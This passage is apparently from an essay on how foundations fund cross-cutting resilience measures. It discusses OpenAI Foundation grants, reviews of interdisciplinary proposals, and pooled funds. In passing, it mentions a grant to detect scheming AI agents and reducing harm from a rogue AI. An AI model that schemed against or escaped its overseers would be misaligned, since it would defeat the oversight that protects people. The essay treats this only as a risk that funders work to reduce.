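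On October 1, 2026, his essay was still the latest news on resilience on the OpenAI Foundation's home page, while other programs had announced more. The foundation's first $100 million for life sciences came in April. According to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*, it gave another $100 million in August to widen access to hepatitis C treatment, its largest gift so far. The medical datasets received more than $125 million in September, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. The foundation may have made resilience grants without publicizing them, so this is weak evidence of neglect. But it suggests that a large commitment to resilience can take a long time to produce visible projects, even when one organization controls all the money.

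OpenAI has moved faster where it has something to sell. The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will provide subsidized access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support, at first mainly to American water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar offer of its biology model to vetted developers working on biodefense. This help may be valuable, but the $1 billion figure depends partly on how OpenAI prices its own products. A company with products to sell is also likely to neglect defenses that don't use them, such as teaching water utility staff to run pumps by hand.

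### Whether the specialists were right to say no

Cross-cutting measures may lack champions because specialists have looked at them and found them weaker than the alternatives. Funders shouldn't dismiss this explanation, because neglect alone doesn't show that a measure is undervalued, just as the energy efficiency gap doesn't prove that home insulation is a bargain. Both this explanation and the institutional one predict that cross-cutting measures will go unfunded, so a list of what funders paid for isn't enough to tell which is right.

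The most direct evidence would come from having each program score every proposal, including the rejected ones, for its benefit in that program's own area, and then adding up the scores. A rejected measure that scored 6, 6 and 6 would have lost the grant because the budget was divided, but the specialists would have been right to reject one that scored 2, 2 and 2. Coefficient Giving could try this cheaply by asking its AI and biosecurity staff to score the same 20 rejected proposals. The totals would only be as good as the estimates, but they would show whether the original decisions had missed part of a proposal's benefit.

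Another test is to compare results. If panels hold cross-cutting proposals to a higher standard, the ones that barely win funding should do better than specialized proposals that barely win it. Sun and colleagues compared 958 matched pairs of researchers in Britain. Those funded by several councils published about as many papers as those funded by one, but their papers received fewer citations within five years. This is slight evidence against a hidden higher standard, although interdisciplinary work may take longer to gain recognition, and the comparison wasn't limited to grants near the cutoff. This test mostly can't be used for measures against AI catastrophe, because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented.

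Changing how proposals are judged is more promising. The European network COST, which pays for researchers in different countries to work together, asks applicants to name up to five research areas and finds reviewers with matching expertise, instead of using disciplinary panels. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied 1,928 proposals and 5,330 reviews under this system and found that whether a proposal was interdisciplinary had a negligible effect on its score.

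If interdisciplinary proposals were simply worse, they should have fared worse at COST too. Seeber (2022), in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, suggests that a panel may see a mixed proposal as an inferior version of the specialized ones beside it. He draws on an experiment by the psychologist Dan Ariely, in which people preferred whichever of two faces appeared next to an uglier version of itself. But COST funds networks rather than research projects, and mixed proposals may be better suited to networks. A funder could settle the question by sending the same proposals to specialized panels and to a mixed committee and comparing the decisions.

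### Pooling the money and the judgment

A foundation can reduce the problem without abolishing its programs. In the example, it could take a third of each program's budget to pay for the cross-cutting measure. The total would rise from 27 units to 36, almost as much as the committee achieved, and no program would be worse off. Separate organizations could get the same result with conditional pledges, in which each promises its share only if all the others pay. The structural program then can't gain by waiting for the others to fund the measure, because without its share the measure fails and the program gets 8 units instead of 11.3.

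Funders can pool their money and still consider each threat separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, runs a joint AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including a project to detect scheming AI agents and another to detect engineered proteins that mimic biological threats. But the fund invited proposals separately for biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content, so applicants with a proposal useful in all four areas would have had to choose one.

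Research funders have tried changing who judges proposals. FWO, the main research funder in Flanders, lets applicants choose an interdisciplinary panel with members from every scientific domain. The panel gets three outside reviews instead of the usual two, and a separate score for interdisciplinarity counts for 20 percent. These rules could help good interdisciplinary proposals, but they also reward applicants for adding a field they don't need.

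COST's approach of matching reviewers to each part of a proposal seems better suited to robust measures, and there is some evidence that it works. A funder could ask a virologist how much a respirator program would reduce harm from terrorists, and an alignment researcher how much it would reduce harm from a rogue AI, without asking either whether to fund it. Someone with no program of their own to protect would then add up the estimates.

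A permanent resilience fund would give cross-cutting measures an owner, with staff who could build careers on them. But the other programs could then stop considering such proposals, since these would be somebody else's job. In the example, a new fund with only $3 million to spend could leave the measure worse off, because the three programs would no longer feel responsible for the other $7 million.
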